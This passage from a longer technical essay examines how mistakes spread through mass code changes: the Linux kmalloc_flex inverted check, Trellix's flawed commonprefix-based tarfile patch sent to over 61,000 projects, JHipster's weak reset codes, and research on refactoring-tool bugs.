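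1. `kmalloc_flex()` is a macro, which means that the compiler copies its code into every place that uses it. Clang could therefore establish in advance that this request would always fail.
2. The request is part of `net_dev_init()`, which sets up networking when the kernel starts and gives up if the request fails. Clang removed the rest of that function, because it could never run.
3. The removed code included the only line that changed a variable called `dev_boot_phase` from 1 to 0. Clang then treated the variable as always being 1.
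4. `register_netdevice()` deliberately halts the kernel if `dev_boot_phase` is still 1. In the compiled code it always did so and never returned to its caller. objtool printed a warning because the function was not on its list of functions that never return.

Torvalds concluded that the macro was too complicated for Clang and that the only option was probably to undo the whole conversion. Ten minutes later Cook proposed removing the test from `kmalloc_flex()`. At 15:01 Torvalds found the stray `!` and acknowledged that Clang had probably not caused the problem.

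Torvalds committed the fix at 15:12, just over four hours after the merge and about three hours and twenty minutes after announcing it. He removed the whole test, not just the `!`, because he did not want such a check in a basic memory function, so `kmalloc_flex()` no longer rejects a count that is too large for its counter. He had confirmed that Clang's output looked normal again, but had to leave on errands before fully checking the fix.

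This one edit to a shared header file fixed every call site. If the mistake had been in the text the script wrote into each file, someone might have had to restore the old files or run Coccinelle again.

Meanwhile Eric Biggers, another kernel developer, had been bisecting to find out why a kernel would not start. Bisecting means repeatedly testing a version halfway between one that works and one that doesn't, until only the change that caused the failure remains. Biggers (2026) reported at 17:08 that this had taken a while and that Torvalds's fix had turned up only afterwards.

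Clang's output happened to be garbled enough for objtool to warn about it, which made the cause quicker to find, according to the fix's commit message, reproduced in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/include/linux/slab.h, branch v7.0-rc7* (2026). Biggers's experience suggests that people would have noticed the failure anyway when they started the kernel, but would have needed longer to explain it. The warnings depended mainly on the code around one call. Most functions that fail to get memory just report an error to their caller, which gives objtool nothing to warn about. Even in `dev.c`, only one of the two `kmalloc_flex()` edits produced the warnings.

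### Which compilers and call sites the fault affected

The reported failures all came from builds that used Clang. Biggers used version 21.1.8, and Cook reproduced the objtool warning with version 20. Biggers explained that with versions before 22, the kernel code could not identify a structure's counter and assumed it was as large as `size_t`, the type of the count. On a 64-bit machine, every count fit in a counter of that size, so the inverted test refused every request.

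Cook had contributed to this the day before the merge. On 20 February, Cook reported that a Clang problem found in build tests had delayed the request. The solution, for current versions of Clang, was to switch off the compiler feature that identifies counters.

It seems doubtful that compiling the kernel with a pre-release version of Clang 22 would have avoided the fault, as Biggers believed it would. If the compiler can identify the counter, the inverted test still rejects every count that fits and accepts only those that are too large. The same reasoning applies to GCC, the other main compiler, although none of the three developers described a failure with it. The test's definition better supports Torvalds's view that the code should not have started successfully anywhere.

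The fault affected only calls in the `kmalloc_flex()` family. `kmalloc_obj()` and `kmalloc_objs()` do not use the test, so the great majority of the edits worked. Failures were almost perfectly correlated within the `kmalloc_flex()` edits. The discussion gives no exact number of flexible-array call sites, but a later edit by Torvalds, *Convert 'alloc_flex' family to use the new default GFP_KERNEL argument*, provides a rough measure. It changed flexible-array calls in 310 files, about 4% of the number in the original conversion. It skipped calls spread over several lines and calls with other memory settings, so the true number of files was somewhat higher.

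### What the tests had covered

Cook had tested the conversion widely, but mostly by compiling it. The merge message, *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-treewide-v7.0-rc1'* (2026), lists builds for 18 processor architectures. For four of them, including the ones used in most PCs and phones, Cook compiled the kernel with as many features as possible enabled. The other 14 builds used the default configuration. None of these builds could test the logic of `kmalloc_flex()`, because a condition with an extra `!` is still valid C.

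Cook had also made the converted code available to 0-day, an automatic service that compiles developers' versions of the kernel and emails them about errors. It had found several type mismatches during the development cycle, but Cook was frustrated that it had never reported the objtool warning, which appeared readily with an ordinary release of Clang.

The new functions had received some review. Cook, in *[PATCH v6 0/5] asdf*, lists five earlier versions, the first from July 2024, and notes that the sixth moved the flexible-array function into a separate patch for easier review. The functions then spent the whole development cycle in linux-next, a version of the kernel that combines changes awaiting release so that people can test them together. But Biggers pointed out that the conversions to `kmalloc_flex()` were never there. If hardly any code calls a function, it can stay in linux-next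 for months without anyone discovering that it is broken. According to the message with the fix, the conversion was the first thing to show that the new functions did not work.

Torvalds complained that the patch must have been compiled but never otherwise tested. Cook replied that the converted kernel had started in earlier tests, but that recent weeks had mainly been spent compiling it to find type mismatches. Cook was also surprised by the failure. The earlier tests may have used code from before the confusing change of name, though Cook did not say when that change was made. If so, Torvalds's complaint was too sweeping, but the earlier tests did not show whether the code he merged would work.

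The conversion was kept out of linux-next because it touched so many lines that it would have conflicted with other developers' work, and because Cook considered it too large to send by email. Cook later apologised and described the lack of time in linux-next as a risk of such large refactors. Skipping linux-next also meant that some people learned of the change late. Uytterhoeven (2026), who maintains some of the affected files, noticed the edits after the merge and had to search for the discussion because the commits did not link to one.

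But the difficulty with linux-next does not explain the missing test. Biggers's kernel failed to start on the merged version, so starting a Clang build of that version once would have revealed the fault.

### Two call sites that would not compile

On 23 February Guenter Roeck found a different error in User Mode Linux, a form of the kernel that runs as an ordinary program on another Linux system. Roeck (2026), in *treewide: Replace kmalloc with kmalloc_obj for non-scalar types*, reported that it no longer compiled. The compiler rejected two calls in one file, including this one, which appears here with two long names shortened:

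```diff
-	irq_req_buffer = kmalloc_array(SIZE,
-				       sizeof(struct req *),
-				       GFP_KERNEL);
+	irq_req_buffer = kmalloc_objs(struct req *,
+				      SIZE, GFP_KERNEL);
```

The programmer had declared `irq_req_buffer` as a pointer to a whole array, but the new function returns a pointer to the array's first item. Both point to the same place in memory, but they have different types in C. The old function returned `void *`, which C converts to either type automatically.

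The compiler reported this error at particular calls to `kmalloc_objs()`, giving the file, the line numbers and the two conflicting types, so the error did not need to be traced. The function itself worked correctly, and other calls to it were unaffected. By contrast, `kmalloc_flex()` compiled without errors and failed when the kernel ran, and the only earlier warnings named functions that did not call `kmalloc_flex()`.

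Cook had missed User Mode Linux in the build tests, so a simple compile error remained until after the merge. Cook sent a proposed fix the same day. Adding another configuration to the tests is an effective way to catch such errors. But building for 18 architectures was no more likely to catch the inverted condition than building for one, because every compiler received the same valid but wrong code.

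### An edit that was easier to check

While reading the converted code, Torvalds had noticed that almost all the new calls, about 90%, ended with the setting `GFP_KERNEL`, so he made it the default and removed it from those calls. For example, `kmalloc_obj(*aper, GFP_KERNEL)` became `kmalloc_obj(*aper)`. This was another edit to thousands of files, made on the same day the first had failed. He wanted it finished before the first test release of Linux 7.0 because developers already had to deal with changes to those lines.

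The method was deliberately crude. Torvalds, in *Convert 'alloc_obj' family to use the new default GFP_KERNEL argument*, used `sed`, a program that substitutes text one line at a time and takes no account of syntax:

```
sed -i 's/\(alloc_objs*(.*\), GFP_KERNEL)/\1)/'
```

The command finds a call to one of the new functions and deletes `, GFP_KERNEL` before a closing bracket on the same line. It misses calls that continue onto another line, but this was harmless because the functions still accepted the argument. The command could also delete the argument from a different call on the same line, but the compiler would normally reject a call with a missing argument.

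The results of such a simple rule are easy to verify because each new line should match the old one except for the deleted text, and a short program can check that for thousands of lines. Torvalds checked the changes by eye and with scripts, and also booted the resulting kernel. Booting it mattered because comparing lines would not have revealed the fault in `kmalloc_flex()`. Torvalds admitted that reading the cases, of which there were about 15,000, became tedious very quickly after the first few hundred.

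Torvalds handled the flexible-array functions in a separate run. For calls spread over two lines, he tried Coccinelle, but it stopped partway with an internal error, probably because of a mistake in the script. He instead adapted the `sed` command for cases where `GFP_KERNEL` stood alone on the second line, as described in the Linux kernel's *Convert more 'alloc_obj' cases to default GFP_KERNEL arguments*. He left unchanged a few hundred calls that were more complicated.

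Cook then wrote a Coccinelle rule for the remaining cases. It matched any arguments before `GFP_KERNEL`, across any number of lines, and changed 415 files. *Convert remaining multi-line kmalloc_obj/flex GFP_KERNEL uses* (Cook, 2026) reports that the tests this time included starting the kernel, with one build from GCC 15.2.1 and one from Clang 20.1.8, both for ordinary PCs.

In his fix for the inverted test, Torvalds named as causes both the commit that introduced the test and 69050f8d6d07, the conversion that put it to use. The header file's history shows no further fixes to the new functions up to the seventh test release of Linux 7.0. In *Backport object allocation APIs and two fscrypt fixes*, posted in July 2026, Biggers (2026) proposed adding the functions to the older Linux 6.12 so that developers could more easily copy later bug fixes into it. That version left out the code for setting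 counters, as did Biggers's earlier version for Linux 6.18.

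## What happens when a faulty fix is sent to thousands of separate projects?

Torvalds repaired every faulty `kmalloc_flex()` call in the Linux kernel within hours by editing one shared header file. Nobody can do that when the same mistake is in thousands of projects with different owners. Over several months in 2022 and 2023, the security company Trellix offered a fix to more than 60,000 open-source projects. The fix stopped the most obvious form of an attack but missed a similar one, and every project that accepted it unchanged received the same mistake.

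Trellix wanted to remove a flaw in how Python programs unpack tar archives, which bundle many files into one. A file's name in an archive can include folders, and `..` means the folder above. If a program unpacks an archive into `/srv/data` and the archive contains a file called `../../etc/passwd`, Python's `tarfile` module could write it to `/etc/passwd`, where Linux keeps its list of users. An attacker only has to get someone to unpack the archive. Security researchers call this path traversal, and the flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2007-4559.

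Python's developers learned of the flaw in 2007 but only added a warning to the documentation, according to The Daily Swig's *Warning added to Python documentation was deemed preferable to a patch*. Trellix estimated that about 350,000 open-source projects contained the unsafe code, and complained that nearly all the teaching material showed programmers the wrong way to use `tarfile`.

### Scan, patch, fork, pull request

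At the start of the campaign Trellix had 588,840 repositories to analyse and expected to patch more than half of them. A repository is the store of a project's code, in this case on the website GitHub. Trellix automated the work in these steps:

1. GitHub supplied a list of repositories and files that contained the words `import tarfile`.
2. Trellix's program copied each repository and ran Creosote on it. Creosote is a scanner that searches the syntax tree for unsafe uses of `tarfile`.
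3. If Creosote found one, the program edited the file, saved the old and new versions, and deleted its copy of the repository.
4. Later, the program created a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository on GitHub, and put the edited file in it.
5. It then opened a pull request, a proposal to copy the edit back into the original project. The project's owner could accept or reject it.

Before replacing a file in step 4, the program checked that the owner had not changed it since the scan. This check kept Trellix from overwriting new work, but it did not test whether the patch was correct. Kasimir Schulz, who co-led the campaign, said scanning and patching a repository took seconds, while a skilled developer would need minutes.

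It is less clear what people reviewed. Trellix wrote that it had automated most of the process "except for quality control", and that it went through the list of saved patches before sending them. The Daily Swig's *More than 61,000 vulnerabilities patched and counting* describes quality control as the project owners' job. Trellix also called the patches unique to each project, but the edited files differed mainly in the code around the patch. Trellix inserted the same functions each time, so a careful reading of one patch could have exposed the fault in all of them.

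### A check that compares characters

In simplified form, the patch used this function to decide whether a file would stay inside the target folder:

```python
def is_within_directory(directory, target):
    folder = os.path.abspath(directory)
    file = os.path.abspath(target)
    return os.path.commonprefix([folder, file]) == folder
```

A second function, `safe_extract()`, applied the check to every file in the archive before unpacking any of them. If any file failed, the function stopped with an error.

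The first two lines inside `is_within_directory()` work out the full paths and remove any `..`. The last line finds what the paths have in common at the start and tests whether this is the whole of the target folder's path. The trouble is that `os.path.commonprefix()` compares single characters and takes no account of where a folder's name ends. Here is the result for three files in an archive that a program unpacks into `/srv/data`:

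| Name in the archive | Full path | Common prefix | Patch's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | `/srv/data/file` | `/srv/data` | accept (correct) |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `/` | reject (correct) |
| `../data-other/file` | `/srv/data-other/file` | `/srv/data` | accept (wrong) |

The folder `/srv/data-other` is next to `/srv/data`, not inside it, but its path begins with the same nine characters. Another Python function, `os.path.commonpath()`, compares whole folder names. For the last file it returns `/srv`, so the check would correctly fail.

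The patch blocked the attack Trellix warned about, in which a file is written to an unrelated location outside the target folder. It also blocked names that give a full path, such as `/etc/passwd`. It still allowed writing to files and folders beside the target whose names begin with the target's name. This is a much smaller gap, but it could matter to a website that unpacks uploads into folders called `user1`, `user2` and so on, because the user with the folder `user1` could write into `user10`.

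Changing `commonprefix` to `commonpath` could still let an archive write outside the target folder through a symbolic link, which is an entry that redirects to another location. If the first entry is a link called `shortcut` that leads to `/etc`, and the second is a file called `shortcut/file`, the second path appears to be inside the target folder. The check runs before either entry is on the disk, so it has no link to follow. Without further protection, `tarfile` would then create the link and write the file to `/etc`.

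### From pip to the patch

In *Deprecate confusing APIs like "os.path.commonprefix()"*, Larson (2026), who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, traced the function to pip, the program that installs Python packages. pip's developers added `is_within_directory()` in 2019, and Trellix's version is almost identical, so Larson believes that Trellix copied it. Copying it would have seemed safe in 2022, because pip is one of the most widely used Python programs and nobody had yet discovered that its check was faulty.

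Programmers had been misunderstanding `commonprefix()` for much longer. By 1991 it was in Python's module for handling file paths, although it works on any text. Armin Rigo told Python's developers in 2002 that this location had caused confusion, and they added a note to the documentation that the function might return invalid paths. In 2013 a security audit of SecureDrop, a system that lets whistleblowers send files to journalists, found a path traversal flaw with the same cause. Python 3.5 introduced the right function, `commonpath()`, in 2015, seven years before Trellix sent its patches.

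Soon after the campaign ended, *Proof of concept on how to exploit the fix/mitigation from TrellixVulnTeam* (disconnect3d, 2023) demonstrated the fault with a short program published on 7 April 2023. The program creates an archive containing a file called `../tmpXXX`, then unpacks the archive into `./tmp` using Trellix's functions, which accept the file.

pip kept the same faulty function for almost three more years. On 2 February 2026 Larson's notice, *Limited path traversal when installing wheel archives*, announced the flaw as CVE-2026-1703 and rated it as low severity, since an attacker could not normally use it to replace a program. The main correction was a single word. openSUSE's *CVE-2026-1703.patch* shows `commonprefix` becoming `commonpath`, with the rest of the function unchanged. Anyone who had traced Trellix's function back to pip in 2023 could have made the same correction then.

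### What the maintainers objected to

Trellix sent its pull requests from an account called TrellixVulnTeam, with a standard message inviting owners to use the patch or write their own. Several maintainers (the people who look after a project) objected, though not to `commonprefix()`.

In one pull request, TrellixVulnTeam's *CVE-2007-4559 Patch*, the maintainer vaughnbetz pointed out that the patch repeated the two functions in three places and suggested putting them in one shared file. The project's automatic tests then failed with the message "seeking backwards is not allowed". Python gives this error when a program tries to go back in an archive opened as a stream, which it can read only once from start to finish. `safe_extract()` reads through the archive to check the names, then tries to return to the beginning to unpack the files. This second fault in the patch affected legitimate archives,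 but the maintainer found it before accepting the patch because it raised an error.

On another project, automatic checks of a pull request from TrellixVulnTeam (2022) reported that the patch introduced a syntax error. The tests failed on Linux and Windows, and the pull request was still open six months later.

Replying to TrellixVulnTeam's *Patching CVE-2007-4559*, the maintainer wasertech doubted that the project was at risk, because its data came from a mostly trusted source, but still wanted the patch. Like vaughnbetz, wasertech disliked the repeated code and proposed a single function that the rest of the project could import. Both were right to object to the repetition. The function was faulty, though neither knew it, and a project with one shared copy would later have only one place to correct.

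Some developers adapted the patch. nulano received it for a personal project, simplified it, extended it to zip files and submitted the result to Pillow, a Python library for images (*CVE-2007-4559 patch when building on Windows*, 2022). Pillow's maintainers accepted it within eight days, with a gentle reminder to normally report security problems through the project's own procedure. The developers of pypdfium2, a library for PDF files, made their own change and thanked Schulz in their release notes, which Safety's *PyPi* reproduces. According to the notes, an attacker could have exploited the flaw only by tampering with a release of one particular package.

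Other pull requests were never merged. In a repository belonging to Microsoft's Azure division, TrellixVulnTeam received an automatic request to agree to a contributor licence. The pull request was still open when the owner archived the repository in March 2023, which made it read-only.

These are only a handful of cases out of more than 61,000, and other maintainers may have spotted the mistake. But many reviewers could have missed it. Each had to decide whether the patch suited one project, and a repeated function or a failed test is much easier to notice than a wrong choice between two similarly named library functions. The check accepts an ordinary archive and correctly rejects a name starting with `../../`, which is the obvious test.

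### Patched, submitted and still present

Trellix announced that it had "patched" 61,895 projects. This does not mean that 61,895 owners accepted the patch. The available figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 350,000 | open-source projects with the original flaw (an estimate) | Trellix |
| 61,895 | projects for which Trellix prepared a patch and that it called "patched" | Trellix |
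| over 61,000 | pull requests submitted | Larson, citing a comment on GitHub |
| about 2,700 | search results for `is_within_directory()` in Python files, February 2026 | Larson |

The second and third figures probably describe the same event. Trellix counted a project as "patched" once the edited file was in Trellix's own fork and the owner had received a pull request. The project's users did not get the fix until the owner accepted the pull request.

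The last figure is about 4% of the second, but this percentage is not a reliable measure of the acceptance rate. A project that pasted the function into several files may appear several times. The search also finds pip's original function, copies of pip inside other projects, and functions that have since been corrected without a change of name. It misses projects that accepted the patch and later deleted it, renamed the function or moved their code somewhere the search does not reach. The true number of acceptances could therefore be higher or lower than 2,700. Finding it would require checking the outcome of each pull request.

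### Which later flaws came from the patch

In 2026, security researchers reported the same mistake in several other Python projects. The wording of the code is a clue to where the mistake came from.

The clearest case is pyload-ng, a download manager. GitHub's *GHSA-mvwx-582f-56r7* reproduces a function that takes the same arguments as Trellix's `safe_extract()`, in the same order, and has the same error message, "Attempted Path Traversal in Tar File", followed by the number CVE-2007-4559. The developers had renamed the functions slightly, but it is hard to see how they could have written this independently. Another part of pyload-ng already contained a correct check that used `commonpath()`, but nobody had applied that correction to the function for tar archives, so the faulty copy remained.

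patool, a library for handling archives, probably inherited the mistake too. Sood, in *CVE-2026-29509*, prints its version of `is_within_directory()`, which matches Trellix's line for line. The developers had rewritten `safe_extract()` to unpack the acceptable files first and then report the others, but they kept its name and the line that builds each path. Sood suggests that the author chose `commonprefix()` because its name sounded right. That may well explain the original mistake in pip, but patool's author more likely copied the whole function, either from Trellix's patch or from a project that had accepted it.

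The evidence is weaker for dbt-common, which contains shared code for the data-processing tool dbt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2440* (2026) states that its `safe_extract()` function used `commonprefix()`, so an archive unpacked into `/tmp/packages` could write to `/tmp/packagesevil`. The advisory compares this with the flaw in pip and does not mention Trellix. The function's name is consistent with Trellix's patch, but it is also an obvious name for a function that safely extracts files. A common origin is plausible but unproven without the code's history.

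Programmers can also make the mistake without copying anyone. A message on Openwall's security mailing list (2025) examines cve-bin-tool, which searches software for known flaws. The tool's developers had written a different check, which tested whether a file's path started with the text of the target folder's path. That check would have accepted `/srv/data-other/file` for the same reason as Trellix's patch. But the developers had typed `startsWith` where Python needs `startswith`, so the program stopped with an error and accepted nothing.

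These flaws have modest severity ratings. The advisory for dbt-common rates its flaw 2.0 out of 10, and patool's scored 5.4 on an earlier version of the scale. A victim must unpack a malicious archive, and the attacker can reach only a few locations. A project that accepted Trellix's patch was still safer than before, as long as it could still open its archives. The remaining danger was that its developers had little reason to look at the problem again, because they now had a function called `safe_extract()`.

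### JHipster's generated applications

Trellix modelled its campaign on the work of Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer who had already tried to repair thousands of projects at once. His attempt involved JHipster, a program that generates the initial code for a web application. A generator writes new code rather than editing existing code, but a mistake in its template spreads in the same way as a mistake in a rewriting rule.

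JHipster gave each application a file called `RandomUtil.java`, which created password-reset codes using a random-number generator that was too weak for the purpose. An attacker could request a reset for their own account and use the code they received to calculate the codes that the server would issue next. They could then request a reset for an administrator's account and take it over. A method for the calculation had been public since March 2018, according to OSV's *GHSA-j3rh-8vwq-wh84*, the advisory for the Kotlin version of JHipster.

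JHipster's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2019-16303, in version 6.3.0 of the generator, released in September 2019. The new version produced safe applications but did not fix existing ones. Leitschuh estimated that GitHub held up to 14,600 vulnerable applications.

The Daily Swig's *Nearly 4,000 pull requests were issued to fix dependant projects* reports that Leitschuh and colleagues sent 3,880 pull requests over 16 hours one weekend, about four a minute. They used a code-rewriting tool by Moderne's Jon Schneider and had support from GitHub's security team. The pull requests equalled about 27% of Leitschuh's estimate. The Daily Swig called the exercise a success but did not report how many owners accepted the repair, so its judgement applies only to sending the pull requests.

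Leitschuh called the problem "cookie cutter" and hoped to attempt more complex ones. A generator had written the faulty file, so it was much the same in every application, and a tool could recognise it reliably. GitHub rates its search rule for these files, *Detect JHipster Generator Vulnerability CVE-2019-16303*, as having very high precision, meaning that it should produce few false alarms. Trellix had a harder task because thousands of programmers had written the code that it needed to change, and some of their programs read archives in a way that its patch did not account for.

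### Why copies outlive the correction

In a single repository, a developer can correct a rule, restore the old files and run the tool again. Trellix could not do this with its patch. It could open a second round of pull requests, but owners who had ignored the first might ignore the next, and those with archived repositories would have to reopen them before accepting a fix. The new rule would also have to search for a different pattern, because the original tool looked for code that unpacked archives without a check, and the patched code now had a faulty one. Trellix's list of pull requests would help find the copies, but not those that developers had passed on to other projects. A search for the function's exact name could miss a version like pyload-ng's.

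Larson advised projects that used Trellix's function to switch to `commonpath()` themselves, which depends on the owners hearing about it. Larson had tested the uses of `commonprefix()` in the most popular Python packages and found none that were vulnerable, but this doesn't show that the many smaller packages are safe. The advisories for pyload-ng and dbt-common came out later in the year.

The copies did all call Python's `commonprefix()` function, which a single person could edit, much as the kernel's calls all used one header file. If Python's developers had changed the function to compare whole folder names, every copy would have become correct as soon as its users updated Python. But some programs use `commonprefix()` for text unrelated to folders, or rely on exactly what it does with paths. One reader who commented on Batchelder's *What's the point of os.path.commonprefix?* had needed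 that behaviour. Another developer had already warned in 2002, when Rigo complained, that changing the function might break existing code. Torvalds did not face this risk, because no working code depended on the inverted test.

Python's developers instead deprecated the function, meaning they advise against using it and may later remove it. They accepted the change, sethmlarson's *gh-74453* (2026), on 5 February 2026, and it takes effect in Python 3.15. They have not set a date for removal. If they remove `commonprefix()`, each remaining copy of Trellix's check will stop with an error before it unpacks anything. This will expose a fault that currently produces no error message, but it will also prevent legitimate archives from being unpacked.

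Developers can find calls to `commonprefix()` sooner with a checker. Ruff now has a rule, described in Astral's *os-path-commonprefix*, that reports these calls and can replace them with `commonpath()`. Astral marks the replacement as unsafe because the two functions give different results. This is a sensible precaution, since the rule will run on code Astral has never seen. The rule doesn't help projects that don't use Ruff.

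Python 3.12 also added filters to `tarfile` that reject dangerous entries, a better defence against the original flaw. Python's developers added them to later releases of four older versions as well. patool used a filter on Python 3.12 and above, so its faulty check ran only on older versions. At first, however, the filters were off by default, so using one meant editing each program again.

Even pip's one-word correction was slow to reach some users. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, supplies its own copies of pip and treats the flaw as low priority because few users are likely to encounter a malicious package of this kind. In May 2026, more than three months after the announcement, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-1703* (2026) still listed pip as vulnerable in releases from 18.04 to 26.04.

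## How often do refactoring tools change what a program does, and through which errors?

2to3, the Linux conversion and Trellix's patch show how a mistake spreads, but a few known cases can't show how common such mistakes are. The best evidence of that comes from tests of the refactoring tools in Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, three programs for writing Java. A programmer picks an edit from a menu, such as renaming a function, and the tool makes it wherever it's needed. Unlike 2to3, these tools can look up the type of each variable. Researchers have tested them since 2007 and found hundreds of bugs, many of them silent errors. No study has measured how many edits go wrong in ordinary use.

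### How a tool decides that an edit is safe

*Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines* (Daniel, Dig and colleagues, 2007) describes how refactoring tools usually work. The programmer chooses a refactoring, and the tool checks that the edit is safe before rewriting the code. Each refactoring has its own checks, called preconditions. For instance, before moving a function into another part of the program, the tool must check that no function there has the same name and parameters. If a precondition fails, the tool refuses the edit or shows a warning.

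A complete set of preconditions would stop every edit that changes the program's behaviour. Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013) write in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* that proving a set complete for all of Java is very hard, so developers work from informal lists. They recount that Opdyke proposed preconditions for a number of refactorings in 1992, and that two other researchers later showed that these were insufficient. The informal lists also go out of date as Java gains new features.

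Adding more preconditions can make a tool refuse edits that would have been safe. Developers take this seriously. Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues found in *Detecting overly strong preconditions in refactoring engines* that 32% of the test suites of Eclipse and JRRT, a research tool for Java, dealt with needless refusals. In an earlier experiment, Soares and others ran 27 refactorings on 42,774 generated programs and looked for edits that one tool made correctly and another refused. They found 17 kinds of needless refusal in Eclipse and seven in JRRT.

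### A method that moves and then calls something else

Java programmers group functions, which they call methods, into classes. One class can extend another, which means that it inherits the other's methods and may replace some of them with its own. In this example from Soares and colleagues, slightly shortened, `B` extends `A` and replaces the method `k`:

```java
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
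}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }
    public int test() { return m(); }
}
```

The word `super` makes Java use the parent class's version of a method, so `m()` calls the `k` in `A`, and `test()` returns 1.

Suppose a programmer wants to move `m` into the parent class, a refactoring called Pull Up Method. The line `super.k()` would not compile there, because it would now refer to the parent of `A`, which has no `k`. Eclipse 3.7 therefore changed `super` to `this`, which stands for the object that the program is working with:

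```java
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
    int m() { return this.k(); }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
    public int test() { return m(); }
}
```

Eclipse avoided a compile error but introduced a bug that the compiler doesn't catch. When `test()` runs on an object of class `B`, `this.k()` calls the `k` in `B`, even though the call is now in `A`, so `test()` returns 2 instead of 1.

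If `B` did not replace `k`, both versions would return 1, so a developer who tried the refactoring on a simpler program would see nothing wrong. The missing precondition is narrow. The tool should refuse the edit, or at least warn, when the method uses `super` to call a method that the child class replaces.

JRRT made the same mistake, although its developers had used formal methods to make refactoring more reliable. They didn't accept that this was a bug, because they thought a tool only has to preserve what the program actually does, and nothing in this program calls `test()`. Soares and colleagues assumed that any public method might have a caller somewhere. That is the right assumption for a library, since most of its callers are in other people's programs.

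Small details can determine whether the compiler catches an error. In another of their examples, Eclipse renamed a variable in a class so that it hid the parent class's variable of the same name. Code in a third class that was supposed to read the parent's variable then referred to the renamed one instead. The compiler rejected the program because the renamed variable was private. Otherwise, the program would have compiled and used the wrong value.

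Python tools have similar faults. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, tested Rope, a Python refactoring tool, on the TextBlob library. Its `WordList` class is a list that converts every string added to it into a `Word` object, and it has its own `extend` method for adding several items at once. Rope's Inline Method should replace each call to a method with the method's contents and then delete the method. Rope deleted `extend` but left a call to it. The program didn't stop with an error, because `WordList` also inherits an `extend` method from Python's ordinary list. The call ran that method instead and added plain strings.

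### Tests on generated programs

Daniel and colleagues tested 21 refactorings in Eclipse and NetBeans on small, automatically generated Java programs. They checked the results in six ways, which included compiling the new program and applying the opposite refactoring to see whether the original code came back, as it should when something is renamed and then renamed back. If the code differed from the original, a person had to decide whether the two programs behaved alike.

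Testing found 21 bugs in Eclipse and 24 in NetBeans. Seventeen of the Eclipse bugs produced code that didn't compile, three left the edit incomplete, and one changed the program's behaviour. The checks probably missed other behaviour changes, because they compared the text of the programs and not what the programs did when they ran.

Soares and colleagues did run the programs. Their generator, JDolly, produces every possible Java program up to a chosen size, within a small part of the language. After a tool had refactored each program, another program called SafeRefactor examined the result:

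1. It compiled the new program and reported any errors.
2. It listed the methods whose names, parameters and other outward features were the same before and after.
3. It generated random tests that called those methods, usually for a second or two.
4. It ran the tests on both versions and reported any difference.

Running the old and new code on the same input is called differential comparison. For the Pull Up Method example, SafeRefactor generated 78 tests in two seconds, and 64 of them passed on the old program but failed on the new one.

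The researchers generated 153,444 programs and found 120 bugs, more than half of them silent:

| Tool | Refactorings tested | Bugs that prevented compilation | Bugs that changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse 3.7 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| NetBeans 7.0.1 | 9 | 29 | 22 |
| JRRT, first version | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| JRRT, second version | 10 | 1 | 10 |

JRRT's developers fixed 20 of the 24 bugs in the first version and did not accept the other four as bugs. The second version had almost no compilation errors but ten silent ones, nearly as many as the first. Some of those ten may be among the four the developers rejected, but silent errors still proved much harder to eliminate than compilation errors.

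Eclipse's developers had known about some of their tool's silent errors for years. A 2004 report requesting more preconditions for adding a parameter to a method was still open when the researchers wrote.

There were far more failures than bugs. Eclipse's Push Down Method, which moves a method from a parent class to a child class, produced 1,267 programs that did not compile. The researchers grouped these failures by error message, ignoring the names in each message, and counted each of the two resulting groups as one bug.

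These experiments are good at finding bugs, but the failure rate on generated programs is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary code. Most of JDolly's programs had fewer than 15 lines, and each method contained a single statement. The researchers also restricted the generator to features that had caused trouble before, such as child classes that replace a parent's methods. But JDolly left out many common Java features, including interfaces and classes inside other classes, so it could not find bugs that depend on them.

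SafeRefactor can also miss silent errors. It does not directly test a method whose name or parameters have changed. For one refactoring in Eclipse, its tests ran on average only 54% of the refactored program's statements.

### Tests on real projects

In *Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects*, Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues (2013) applied Eclipse's refactorings at many places in five Java projects, including the testing library JUnit and the search library Lucene, and in three C projects. They found 77 new bugs in the Java tool and 43 in the C tool. More than half of the C tool's bugs were in Extract Function, which turns a piece of code into a separate function.

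This study comes closest to giving an error rate. The refactoring failed in 1.4% of attempts on Java code and 7.5% of attempts on C code, and the researchers judged the tools relatively reliable. But they counted an attempt as a failure only if the refactoring itself failed or the project no longer compiled. An edit that compiled but changed the program's behavior, like the one that made `test()` return 2, would have counted as a success. The researchers also chose where to refactor systematically, while programmers refactor code for a reason, so the rate of such failures in daily work could be higher or lower.

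The researchers then checked whether the Java bugs also occurred in other tools. IntelliJ IDEA had 26 of the 69 bugs they report results for, and NetBeans had 24 of 52. Different teams built these tools, but they often overlooked the same cases.

### What the bug reports contain

*An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in 2026 as *Towards Understanding Refactoring Engine Bugs*, examined bugs that users and developers had already reported. For the 2024 version, the researchers collected 1,651 reports of fixed bugs and kept 518 that concerned refactoring, were not duplicates and included an example program. Of these, 240 were for Eclipse, 209 for IntelliJ IDEA and 69 for NetBeans. The Eclipse reports covered 18 years.

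Of the bugs, 242 (47%) left the refactored program unable to compile, and 106 crashed the tool. Only 66 (13%) changed the program's behaviour without a compilation error. The rest were mostly less serious, such as lost comments and mistaken warnings.

The true proportion of silent errors is probably higher than 13%, because people can only report errors they notice. A programmer who notices odd behaviour weeks later may not connect it with a refactoring, whereas a compilation error appears straight away and usually points to the edited line.

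For 326 of the bugs, all in Eclipse or IntelliJ IDEA, Wang and colleagues also had the developers' corrections, which they used to identify the causes:

| Cause | Bugs | Bugs that changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transformation | 165 | 21 |
| Wrong or missing precondition | 62 | 9 |
| Wrong analysis of how code runs or where values go | 51 | 6 |
| Wrong handling of types | 35 | 7 |
| Other | 13 | 0 |

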